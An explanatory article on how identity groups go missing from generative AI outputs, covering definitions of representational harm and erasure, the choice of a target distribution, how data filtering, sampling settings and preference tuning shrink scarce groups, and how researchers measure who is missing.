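# Missing groups in generative AI outputs: representational harm and the choice of a target distribution

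## What it means for a group to be missing from AI output

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Most prompts are underspecified, meaning that they leave many details open. For example, "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, race or age, but a photo of a person has to show something of all three, so the image model supplies these details. The details left open include identity categories, which are social groupings based on traits such as gender, race, disability, religion, caste, age or sexual orientation. When a model answers many underspecified prompts, some groups rarely or never appear. Researchers disagree about when such an absence is harmful and who should appear instead.

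### One picture and a thousand

One picture of a man is not enough to distinguish a model that never draws women from one that draws them half the time, because both could produce it. More pictures make the difference clear. A model with even odds would draw ten men in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. In a thousand pictures, it would nearly always draw between 469 and 531 men, so a count of 900 would rule out even odds for any practical purpose. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 100 images per occupation with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. They give a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points either way when the true share is near half. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so a thousand images would reduce it to about three points.

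Some real skews are far larger than that. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) gives counts per hundred pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 for five hospital roles. The model drew 98 men and 2 women as surgeons, 99 men and 1 woman as cardiologists, and 100 women and no men as nurses. The true share of men among its nurses could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so the model may sometimes draw a male nurse. But its output differs from the American workforce, where 87 per cent of registered nurses are women, according to the official figures that Gupta and Brown use. A model that matched that figure would draw only women in about one in a million sets of a hundred pictures. Adding "beautiful" to the prompt raised the number of women from 2 to 25 of the hundred surgeons and from 21 to 79 of the hundred paramedics.

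A model's output distribution for a prompt is the shares in which groups appear when it answers that prompt many times, which can be measured by counting pictures. A target distribution is the shares in which someone believes the groups ought to appear, so counting alone cannot establish it. Audits often compare outputs with real-world figures. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), for example, uses American demographic data. Such figures become a target only when someone maintains that the outputs should match them.

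The choice of target distribution can change whether a group counts as underrepresented. When asked for teachers, the newest model that Gupta and Brown tested drew 45 men and 55 women in 100 pictures. That is five points from equal shares, well inside the margin of error. But women are 74 per cent of American elementary teachers, and the same pictures fall 19 points short of that figure.

### Harm by portrayal and harm by allocation

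Kate Crawford gave the field the terms "allocative harm" and "representational harm" in *The Trouble with Bias*, her 2017 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. An allocative harm, in her words as Gizmodo reported them, occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as a mortgage. A representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, or in its failure to portray the group at all. A skewed set of pictures can cause representational harm even though it doesn't deny anyone a job or a loan, at least not in any way an observer could trace. According to Packt Hub's summary of the talk, a loan decision happens at one moment and is easy to count, while portrayals affect attitudes and beliefs slowly and are hard to track.

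A person can suffer a representational harm without an allocative one, or the reverse. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine an applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk but still fit for a loan. The applicant gets the money and so suffers no allocative harm, but suffers a representational harm if the rating wrongly leads them to think less of themselves.

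Representational harm has included absence from early on. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists five kinds of representational harm from Crawford's scheme, including under-representation and ex-nomination. Ex-nomination is the habit of leaving a dominant group unnamed because it is treated as the norm, as when people write "politician" for a man and "female politician" for a woman. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) trace the division of harms to 2017 work by Crawford and by Barocas and others. They write that a system causes representational harm when it shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them, or "fails to recognize their existence altogether".

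Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Many researchers justified studying portrayal by pointing to its possible allocative effects, such as stereotypes that might distort the filtering of résumés, but did not measure those effects. About a fifth of the papers included allocative harm among their motivations, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as harmful in their own right, because language helps maintain social hierarchies. Anyone who rejects that premise will want evidence that a group's absence from AI output causes some further harm, and very few of the surveyed papers offered a way to trace such an effect.

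Television researchers had treated absence as an injury decades earlier. George Gerbner analysed a week of American network drama in each of the years 1967 to 1969 for a chapter in Comstock and Rubinstein's *Television and Social Behavior*, a 1972 government volume. Of 762 leading characters, three quarters or more were male, American, middle or upper class, unmarried and in the prime of life. Gerbner argued that because somebody creates every fictional character for a purpose, the cast shows who counts: "Representation in the fictional world signifies social existence; absence means symbolic annihilation." (Wikiwand's *Symbolic annihilation* credits the sentence to a 1976 work by Gerbner and Larry Gross, but it first appeared in the 1972 chapter.) In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media*, widened the term to cover condemnation and trivialisation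 as well as absence. Tuchman noted that television showed about two men for every woman, although women made up 51 per cent of the population and more than 40 per cent of the labour force. Tuchman also considered how women were portrayed. On one soap opera, the female physicians mostly pulled files from cabinets and filled out forms while men performed the surgery. The media scholar Rosalind Gill, in *Gender*, later remarked on the "extraordinary confidence" of such early analyses. Gerbner's reasoning also applies imperfectly to generative models, since no scriptwriter chooses the gender of each generated nurse. But the part of the argument about what audiences might learn from the cast does not depend on anyone's intention.

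### Absent, misdescribed or without a label

A group can be missing from AI output in several ways, and counting people reveals only some of them. In the simplest case, nobody from the group appears, as when none of the hundred nurses were men. This also happens with text models. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) draws on roughly 150,000 children's stories from five language models. It notes as a limitation that getting stories with non-binary characters, who are neither simply male nor simply female, would have required mentioning them explicitly in the prompt.

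A person can also appear with another group's features. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a news article about a white man who allegedly told a Black customer that a bar was not for Black people and hit him with a bottle. When the researchers used BART, an older language model, to summarise the article, the summary included the victim but called him white. Counting the people in the summary would not reveal a gap, but the summary no longer contains a Black victim of a racist attack.

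A group can also be missing because the labels have no category for it. Gupta and Brown sorted their pictures with DeepFace, a face-analysis program that labeled each face as a man or a woman. No one could be counted as non-binary, whatever the pictures contained, so the absence of non-binary people from the results is not evidence about the image models. The system under study can also lack a category. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that extracts personal details from text and uses a two-way gender classifier, so it cannot output a third answer. Making its outputs more varied would not help until someone changed its categories.

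### When an omission counts as erasure

An omission is the observed absence or near absence of a group from a set of outputs. Erasure is an omission or de-emphasis that somebody judges wrong because it repeats an unjust social pattern. It is easy to move from observing an omission to judging it as erasure without noticing, and Liu and colleagues, who work on language technology, published a definition in June 2026 to make that step explicit. The definition has six components: a de-emphasis, its target, the object of analysis in which it occurs, the base knowledge that object ought to reflect, an alternative to compare it with, and the background conditions that the alternative does less to reproduce.

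A story generator is a good test case. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) used suitable open-ended prompts, including one for a story of at most 100 words in which an American star student mentors a struggling student in a foreign-language class. Suppose a model writes a thousand stories in response to such prompts, each with one main character, and none of those main characters is non-binary.

The target is whoever or whatever the analyst believes has disappeared. Here it could be non-binary people or the idea that there are more than two genders. A model that explained gender diversity well when asked, but never included a non-binary character in a story, would preserve the idea but leave out the people. Liu and colleagues allow for many kinds of target, including a language variety, a history, or one employee whose contributions a meeting summariser repeatedly omits.

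The object of analysis is the output or set of outputs that the analyst examines. One story about a boy and a girl is as little evidence of a missing group as one picture of a male doctor, so in this case the analyst has to examine the whole set of a thousand. Most earlier work on erasure in language technology takes this distributional view. Liu and colleagues urge researchers to look also for cases in which a single output is enough to show erasure, such as their example of a summary that changed a Black victim's race to white.

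The moral judgment depends on background conditions, which are the social or historical patterns that the analyst thinks ought not to continue. For non-binary people, Liu and colleagues draw on a 2021 paper by Sunipa Dev and others, which proposes a cycle in which models learn from text that seldom acknowledges non-binary people and repeat the gap in their output. Readers take the output for knowledge, and writers then leave out or stereotype non-binary characters, which deepens the gap in the next round of text. The later steps are conjecture, but the charge of erasure depends only on the starting point, that society often fails to recognise non-binary people and that this is unjust.

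Leaving a group out is not erasure unless the omission repeats a harmful pattern, and Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of a news report about men in Edinburgh who posed as police officers to rob tourists. The summariser dropped every nationality, including those of the Chilean and Chinese victims, as well as the suspects' southern European origin. The researchers could not identify a harmful pattern that the omission would repeat, so they did not call it erasure. They were also not sure that including the nationalities would have made the summary better.

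Base knowledge is whatever the output ought to draw on. For a summary, it is the source article, so a summariser cannot erase what the article never mentioned. Base knowledge is harder to identify for fiction. A request to retell a fairy tale with a fixed cast would limit it to that cast, but an open request for a story about students allows anyone in society to appear, including non-binary students. Someone who thinks a story need not reflect anything will reject this last claim. Liu and colleagues accept that these expectations are social products and differ between users, so their definition cannot settle this disagreement.

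The alternative, a better set of stories, has to be specific enough to compare with. It might contain a single non-binary main character, the same share as in the population, or a third of the total. The choice affects what we can conclude from finding no non-binary main characters in a thousand stories. If the right share were one in a hundred, a model that matched it would produce none in a thousand stories only about once in 23,000 attempts, so luck would not be a plausible explanation. If the right share were one in a thousand, a model that matched it would produce none more than a third of the time.

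De-emphasis, finally, is the visible difference between the actual outputs and the alternative. In the story case, the group is simply absent. A group can also be described too generally, as when an image tagger labels a march of women suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", an example that Liu and colleagues take from earlier research. Or someone else can take the group's place. When a user asked Claude and ChatGPT for three female researchers in deep learning, both named Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Liu and colleagues say this erased the women he displaced, because science has a record of overlooking women. They find it harder to claim that the chatbots erased Bengio's own gender, since they know of no harmful pattern that this mistake repeats.

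So the story generator erases non-binary people, provided one accepts the background condition, the broad base knowledge and an alternative large enough that chance cannot explain the zero. Two people could agree on every fact about the thousand stories and still disagree about any of these. The definition helps identify which one they disagree about, but it does not settle the disagreement.

### Erasure as a speech act

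A rival account builds the injustice into the definition and leaves less for the analyst to judge. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) draws on speech act theory, a theory in the philosophy of language that separates the words of an utterance from what the speaker does with them and from what happens as a result. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words, the speaker uses it to make a request, and the result may be that someone passes the salt. The paper treats a language model's output in the same way. The behaviour is an act such as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing. The harm is a result of that act, the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some groups more power, status and opportunity than others.

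The acts differ in how they present similarity and difference. Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike and as different from everyone else, and makes the supposed trait a sign of true membership. Demeaning also sets a group apart and lowers its status, but does not make a trait a sign of true membership. Erasing uses "within-hierarchy similarity" to disempower a group, presenting the hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is. Their example is a sentence denying that bisexuality is real. They list twelve patterns of erasing. Some deny that a group exists or treat two groups as one, while others downplay a history of persecution or dismiss a group's needs because the group is small.

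The thousand stories fit this scheme badly. None of them contains a sentence that denies anything about non-binary people. The nearest pattern on the list is a failure to recognise individuals or groups, and that failure is hard to find in one short story about a boy and a girl. Corvi and colleagues say that their framework covers particular behaviours, not distributions, and only in language, so a thousand male surgeons from an image model also fall outside it unless someone adapts it. The framework is better suited to analysing how a group is described in a model's output than to analysing the group's absence. Liu and colleagues add that it fixes the target in advance as social groups, while their own version leaves the target open.

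The two accounts also disagree about what shows that harm has occurred. For Corvi and colleagues, an output that reproduces a harmful hierarchy entrenches it as soon as it is generated, even before it changes any reader's mind. For Chien and Danks, representational harm consists in changes to people's beliefs, feelings and other mental states that may injure them. On their view, a skewed output is at most evidence that such changes may follow, and stories that nobody reads cause no representational harm. They add that an unflattering association can be acceptable. For example, a model that links low education with low creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly and help to design better policy. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) holds that inaccuracy shows injustice only if it undermines a group's equal standing.

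### The alternative inside every definition

Each account measures outputs against a better alternative, but the wording often obscures what that alternative is. Corvi and colleagues call an erased hierarchy simpler "than it actually is", so their standard is the real variety of social groups. The 2021 survey of gender bias defines under-representation as a disproportionately low presence, which depends on what the presence should be proportionate to. Blodgett and colleagues include a category for language that misrepresents the distribution of groups in the population, which implicitly makes the population the reference. In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, a guide for developers, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe erasure as the extreme of under- or over-representation, which presupposes some notion of the right amount. Liu and colleagues are unusual in making the alternative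 a component that the analyst must specify.

Few researchers who study erasure had specified what the output should look like instead, and Liu and colleagues, who reviewed nine papers on the subject, often had to infer this from the measurements. In a 2023 study of "geographical erasure", Schwöbel and others measured how likely language models were to complete phrases such as "I am from" with each country's name, and compared this with the country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the model should match that distribution rather than, for instance, the home countries of its users. They also question whether the study measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers who live in them. In a 2025 study, Qadri and others compared how much cultural content appeared in models' descriptions of places in the global North and South, which implies that equal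 treatment would be better. Venkit and others, also in 2025, compared machine-written character sketches with the answers of 141 people, sampled to reflect the race and gender mix of the United States.

The same word is used for these different targets, and a model can meet one but not another. A model that named countries exactly in proportion to their number of English speakers would pass the test that Schwöbel and others devised, but it would hardly ever mention a country with few English speakers.

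## How groups drop out of a model's outputs

Several steps determine a group's share of a model's outputs, and each can raise or lower it. People take pictures and write text, developers collect and filter that material, a model learns from what remains, further training adjusts its answers, and the finished product may block some of them. Small losses compound across these steps, so a group can nearly disappear even though no single step removed it.

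### Who gets photographed and captioned

Developers gather much of their training data from the web, where some groups are already scarce. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined CommonPool, a public collection of web images and their captions. They ran face-analysis software on a sample and studied about 11,000 pictures that contained a single face. The software labelled about 41 per cent of these faces female and the rest male. A second method, which compared the faces with a reference set, classed about two thirds of them as White. These figures are estimates, because such software makes mistakes about both gender and race, and does so more often for some groups than for others.

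Captions matter too, because an image model learns what to draw for a word from the pictures captioned with it. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied LAION, the public dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, and found that 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, against 30 per cent for male mechanics. In general, captions mentioned women's gender less often in occupations where more of the pictures showed women. The captions leave the expected gender unnamed, which is ex-nomination at the scale of a dataset.

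The habit makes the less expected group rarer among pictures whose captions don't mention gender. Suppose that 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. At the rates above, captions give the gender of about 14 of the 20 women and 24 of the 80 men. That leaves about 6 women and 56 men whose captions simply call them mechanics, so women are 20 per cent of all the mechanics but only about 10 per cent of those with gender-neutral captions. A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles these gender-neutral captions.

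### Filters that clean the data

Raw web data includes pornography, spam and captions that have nothing to do with their pictures, so developers discard a lot of it. One crude method is a blocklist, which removes any document that contains a forbidden word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied the effect of a blocklist on C4, a large collection of English web text for training language models. Somebody had originally compiled the list to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. (These labels come from a program that classifies dialects, so they describe the writing and not the writer.)

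Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than documents that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents containing "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22 per cent and 36 per cent respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

Still, nearly all of the scarcity of African American English in C4 came from steps before the blocklist or from the classifier, which was trained on tweets and may not recognise dialects well in longer documents. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of the documents that survived the blocklist. The removal rates imply that its share beforehand was only about 0.11 per cent, or one document in 900, so dropping the blocklist would have helped but left the share very low.

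Developers of image models often filter their training data with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. Hong and colleagues applied a standard version of this filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the best-matched 30 per cent. Among pictures with a single face, the share of women fell from about 41 to 38 per cent. The filter removed captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words. It kept 48 per cent of English captions, well above the average, as expected of a model trained on English captions. The researchers use the term "exclusion amplification" for the filter's tendency to remove more of the data about groups that were already scarce.

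The pattern has exceptions. Faces that the second method placed in the Black group passed more often than those in the White group, and girls passed more often than boys. The cause is uncertain. The filter may keep more pictures of some groups because those groups appear more often on websites with careful captions, rather than because of the people in the pictures.

Filtering violent and sexual images out of training data can also reduce how often a model depicts women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered such images from the training data of its image model. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. The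 filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suggested two causes: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers that detected sexual content may have been biased.

Those two percentages are too small to explain on their own why so few of the chief executives were women. If the data had started with equal numbers of women and men, these losses would have left women at about 48 per cent. Either the filters removed a much larger share of the training pictures of female executives, or a later step enlarged a small difference.

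OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the surviving pictures more weight. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI used a classifier to set the weights, which brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each to within about 1 per cent of their original values. OpenAI aimed to match the unfiltered data, but a model trained on that data already produced more pictures of male than female executives. Reweighting also cannot bring back a group if the filter has removed every picture of it.

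### How a lead grows during sampling

A model can also make common outputs more common than they were in its data, which is called sharpening. The simplest form raises each group's probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. With two groups at 30 and 70 per cent and a power of 2, the smaller group's share falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 per cent. The table gives the smaller group's share for other starting shares and powers.

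| Share before | Power of 2 | Power of 3 | Power of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 46% | 44% | 40% |
| 30% | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | almost 0 |

Sharpening barely changes the share of a group that makes up about half of the outputs, but it greatly reduces the share of a small group. At a power of 2, a group that should appear once in a hundred outputs appears about once in ten thousand.

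Language models have a setting called temperature that works this way. A text generator picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before the choice, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. The table therefore applies directly when one word determines a character's identity, as when a story about a doctor continues with "he" or "she".

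Image generators have a comparable setting called guidance, which makes a picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step of drawing, the program compares the model's output with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained small image models on datasets with known skews and varied only the settings. The outputs were less skewed than the data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. The researchers suggest that strong guidance pulls pictures towards the average member of a category.

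The number of drawing steps also affected how often women appeared. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of women fell from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent as the number of steps increased. The measured quality of the pictures stopped improving well before the share of women stopped falling, so part of that fall brought no gain in quality.

### Preference tuning

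After the initial training, developers usually tune a model to give answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the original model to earn high rewards. A penalty, whose strength is written β, discourages the model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty follows a simple rule:

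new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Preference tuning leaves the relative odds of two kinds of picture unchanged if both receive the same reward. If the more common kind receives 2β more, its odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, and a group with 30 per cent of the outputs falls to about 5 per cent. If the less common kind receives 2β more instead, that group rises to 76 per cent. Preference tuning can therefore help or harm a scarce group, depending on which pictures the raters prefer.

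Even a slight preference among raters can remove most of a group from a model's outputs. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if two answers were equally likely at the start and 80 per cent of raters prefer one of them, the preferred answer will appear 99.9999 per cent of the time at a β of 0.1. At the same β, the fall from 30 to 5 per cent in the example above requires raters to choose the more common kind in only 55 of 100 comparisons. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which actual training doesn't reach exactly.

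Slocum and colleagues also tuned a small language model on a standard set of preferences and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories repeatedly used the same name, gender and family relationship. Both printed examples feature a woman called Dr. Amelia, so a model can narrow its outputs without favouring society's dominant group.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that each of five image reward models consistently gave higher scores to certain races or genders when pictures otherwise differed little. It also used two popular reward models, HPS and ImageReward, to optimise pictures of diverse people, and the subjects converged on White people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several reward models trained on human preferences score attractive faces higher. A comparison with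 CLIP, which did not learn from such preferences, suggests that the bias came from the human choices.

### How much variety tuning removes

Studies confirm that tuning often narrows language models' outputs, though few count groups of people. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options, with a 70 per cent chance of the first and 30 per cent of the second. It chose the first in all 200 calls. When they asked it to state the whole distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30. If the same happened with groups of people, a model could state the share of men among nurses accurately and still write only about female nurses.

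Raising the temperature could not fix this. On some tasks, the leading option was so much more probable than the alternatives that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed at most 2.

Jang and colleagues tracked the problem across the training of OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage. The fraction of outputs that would have to change to match the requested distribution was 24 per cent before tuning, and rose to 32, 41 and 44 per cent over the three tuning stages. Tuned models also did worse on average than untuned ones in three other model families. But on the 70/30 task itself, the tuned version of Llama came within 2 percentage points of the target, while the untuned version missed it by 15.

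The choice of training examples seems to matter as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared several versions of Olmo 3, a later model in the same line, by generating 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions that went through the usual series of tuning stages kept 38 and 34 per cent of the original variety. Almost all of the loss in the first version happened in a single stage, when it learned to imitate answers from just two other models. Versions that learned only from automatically calculated rewards, without imitation or preference tuning, kept 93 per cent.

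In creative writing, the fully tuned models' stories had 63 per cent less variety than the original model's, but an AI judge preferred them more than 97 per cent of the time. The versions that kept their variety won only about half of their comparisons. The fully tuned models' stories used a wider vocabulary but were more alike, so a reader who saw only a few of them might not notice that anything was missing.

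*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than the human data they are supposed to match, and that training on examples can correct either too much or too little variation.

### Refusals in the finished product

Companies add further controls around a model before they release it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for example, explains that ChatGPT, which writes the prompts for the image model, refuses to do so for some sensitive topics. Such controls reduce a group's share of outputs if they block it more often than others. Suppose a model draws a group in 30 of 100 pictures, and a safety filter then blocks a fifth of those 30 but only a twentieth of the other 70. The group's share of what users see falls to about 27 per cent. Refusing prompts that name an identity would do more damage, because it would stop users who asked for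 that group.

This step has much less evidence behind it than the earlier ones. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that safety and representation conflict because a safe system should respond consistently, while a representative one should vary. This gives a reason to expect a conflict, but it doesn't show how many people of any group a real product's refusals remove from its outputs.

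### Do models amplify society's biases?

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs are more skewed than its training data or the world. Outputs could match the training data and still be more skewed than the world, so the two comparisons need separate evidence.

Image models often exaggerate real gender imbalances in occupations. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with labour statistics for 75 professions. The share of men in the pictures correlated closely with the real share (0.87), but the imbalances were larger in the pictures. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that models tended to overrepresent men, though they also enlarged female majorities in many occupations. In Gupta and Brown's tests of four versions of Stable Diffusion, women appeared on average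 20 to 31 percentage points less often than in the American workforce.

Sharpening alone cannot explain the results for scientists. Women are 48 per cent of American scientists in the official figures, but only 1 to 18 per cent of the scientists in the models' images. Sharpening has little effect on a group so close to half, and would need a power of about 19 to bring 48 per cent down to 18. The training pictures must already have shown far fewer women, or the captions or some later step must have skewed the outputs towards men.

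The dispute is over how generated pictures compare with the training data. Seshadri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four short prompts. They then measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures were. For engineers, the result depended on which training pictures they used. Women were 10 per cent of the generated engineers and 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures, a gap of 15 points. But the prompts did not mention gender, and among training pictures whose captions did not mention it either, women were also 10 per cent of engineers, so by that comparison the model did not amplify the imbalance.

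The same thing happened across occupations. Amplification averaged 12.6 points when the researchers used every caption that named the occupation, 8.7 when they excluded captions that mentioned gender, and 4.4 when they also selected the captions most similar to the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.7 points, or 2.1 for captions that didn't mention gender. The remaining amplification was still statistically distinguishable from zero.

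This is good evidence that most of the apparent amplification in that model came from the mismatch between detailed captions and bare prompts. Users, who write bare prompts, still get 10 per cent women among their engineers, but the evidence suggests that developers should look for a remedy in the captions. If captions mentioned gender equally often for everyone, or not at all, women would make up 25 per cent of the training images captioned "engineer" with no gender given.

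Later work by Roos and colleagues qualifies this result by showing that the amount a trained model amplifies a skew depends on its settings. In their small models, whose training data they knew exactly, the same model's outputs could be less or more skewed than the data as the settings changed. Their lawyer experiment is weaker evidence of amplification. It shows only that settings change the result, since they did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can roughly copy its data under some conditions and amplify the skew under others, so a claim of amplification needs to state both the comparison and the settings.

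### When a model cannot draw a group on request

The prompts discussed so far did not specify identity. Users can often get around a skewed default by naming the group they want, and for gender this usually works. Seshadri and colleagues found that, given a training caption that stated a gender, Stable Diffusion drew a person of the same gender as in the original picture 98 per cent of the time. For some groups, however, naming the group in the prompt has not been enough to overcome the default.

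Jess Smith is a former Australian Paralympic swimmer whose left arm ends below the elbow. In summer 2025 she uploaded a photo of herself to ChatGPT and asked for a polished version, specifying the missing arm. The BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me* (2025) reports that she tried various prompts and kept getting a woman with two arms or with a metal prosthesis. Another company's app failed the same way. By early October, after the BBC had asked about the problem, ChatGPT could draw her accurately.

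ChatGPT had told Smith that it lacked the data, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot cannot reliably inspect its own training data. OpenAI told the BBC that it had made "meaningful improvements" to its image model and was adding more diverse examples and refining its later training to reduce bias. It did not say which change had fixed Smith's picture. Another user, Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye, still had trouble. She asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a photo, and it also evened out her eyes, even when she explained her condition and told it to leave her face alone.

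Part of the difficulty may have been a general weakness with unusual bodies and objects. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) describes a set of such requests, each allowed three attempts. ChatGPT failed on 11 of them in November 2024 and had improved substantially by July 2025. But a model with this general weakness will still fail people with limb differences far more often than people without them.

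Tuning can also weaken a model's ability to follow such requests, at least in text. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three language models to favour one side of a disagreement over values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, it could identify the matching answer but did not give it.

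The experiment concerned values, not the depiction of people, and its one-sided training was deliberately simpler than a commercial model's. But it separates a one-sided default from a loss of ability, which a count of default outputs would not distinguish. When Dierking and colleagues gave the models extra practice at recognising each side's answers, much of the lost ability returned, but the default changed little.

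## How researchers measure who is missing

To measure who is missing, researchers assign an identity to each person in the outputs and then compare each group's share with a reference distribution. Characters in stories and people in generated pictures are hard to classify because nobody can ask them how they identify.

### Pronouns and names in text

Researchers who study text rely on words that signal identity. *Laissez-Faire Harms*, which collected 500,000 short texts from five language models, inferred gender from pronouns, titles such as "Mx" and "Mr", and words such as "mother" and "boyfriend". The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples to extract these words, because models without this training did worse on under-represented groups such as non-binary characters. About 98 per cent of the gender cues the trained model extracted were correct, and it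 found 97 per cent of those present.

Pronouns aren't a reliable sign of a character's identity, even when they are extracted accurately. A non-binary character whom the story calls "she" counts as a woman. The study inferred sexual orientation from the genders of romantic partners, so a bisexual woman who dates a man counts as part of a heterosexual couple. These errors matter less for recording what readers notice, which was the study's main interest.

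Race is harder to infer because stories seldom state it. About 91 per cent of the responses identified characters by first name only, so *Laissez-Faire Harms* estimated race from names:

likelihood of a race = people with that name who identify with that race / all people with that name

For most races, these likelihoods came from Florida's voter records, in which 27 million people with 447,170 different first names state their own race. A person named Sarah, for example, has a 74.9 per cent likelihood of being White. Ten stories about a character named Sarah therefore add 7.49 characters to the White total and 2.51 to the totals for other races. Earlier research had found this fractional counting less biased than assigning each name entirely to one race.

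Fractional counting can also hide an absence. If a model named every character Sarah, the measured share of people who aren't White would be about 25 per cent. The problem was worst for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The models produced hardly any names with more than a 10 per cent likelihood of belonging to this group, so its measured share came almost entirely from small fractions of names that mostly belong to other people.

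The voter records also have only five racial categories. They count Middle Eastern and North African people as White and group Pacific Islanders with Asians. With these records alone, the researchers could not have discovered that either group was missing, and they would have counted Middle Eastern characters as White. To identify these groups, they added the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country. But people from one country can be of different races, and the researchers expected Wikipedia to contain too many Anglicised names.

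### Classifiers for pictures

For pictures, researchers usually use software that labels faces. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, used a program to find faces, discarded pictures that had none, and kept the largest face in each of the rest. Three classifiers then labelled the face as male or female (98 per cent accurate on test photographs of real people), as under 40 or older (95 per cent), and as one of seven races (77 per cent).

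A race classifier that is wrong 23 per cent of the time can hide the fact that a group is missing entirely. If everyone in a set of pictures were White and the errors were spread evenly across the other six categories, the results would show almost 4 per cent of each. Real errors are not spread evenly, so some groups would be overcounted more than others.

Some identities are not visible in a person's face. To study disability, Jung and colleagues used another program to list the objects in each picture and checked the list for a wheelchair. They classified everyone else in pictures of disabled people as having a cognitive, visual or hearing impairment. A person with a prosthetic leg and no wheelchair would therefore be put in the wrong group.

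The gender classifier, like the program Gupta and Brown used, has no category for non-binary people, so it may have the same gap as the outputs it is meant to check. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that binary gender labels oversimplify identity and may reinforce those categories.

### Clustering instead of labelling

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues argued that generated people don't exist, so they have no gender or ethnicity for a classifier to identify correctly. The pictures only have features that viewers interpret as signs of identity. As an early alternative to labelling, the researchers grouped the pictures by similarity.

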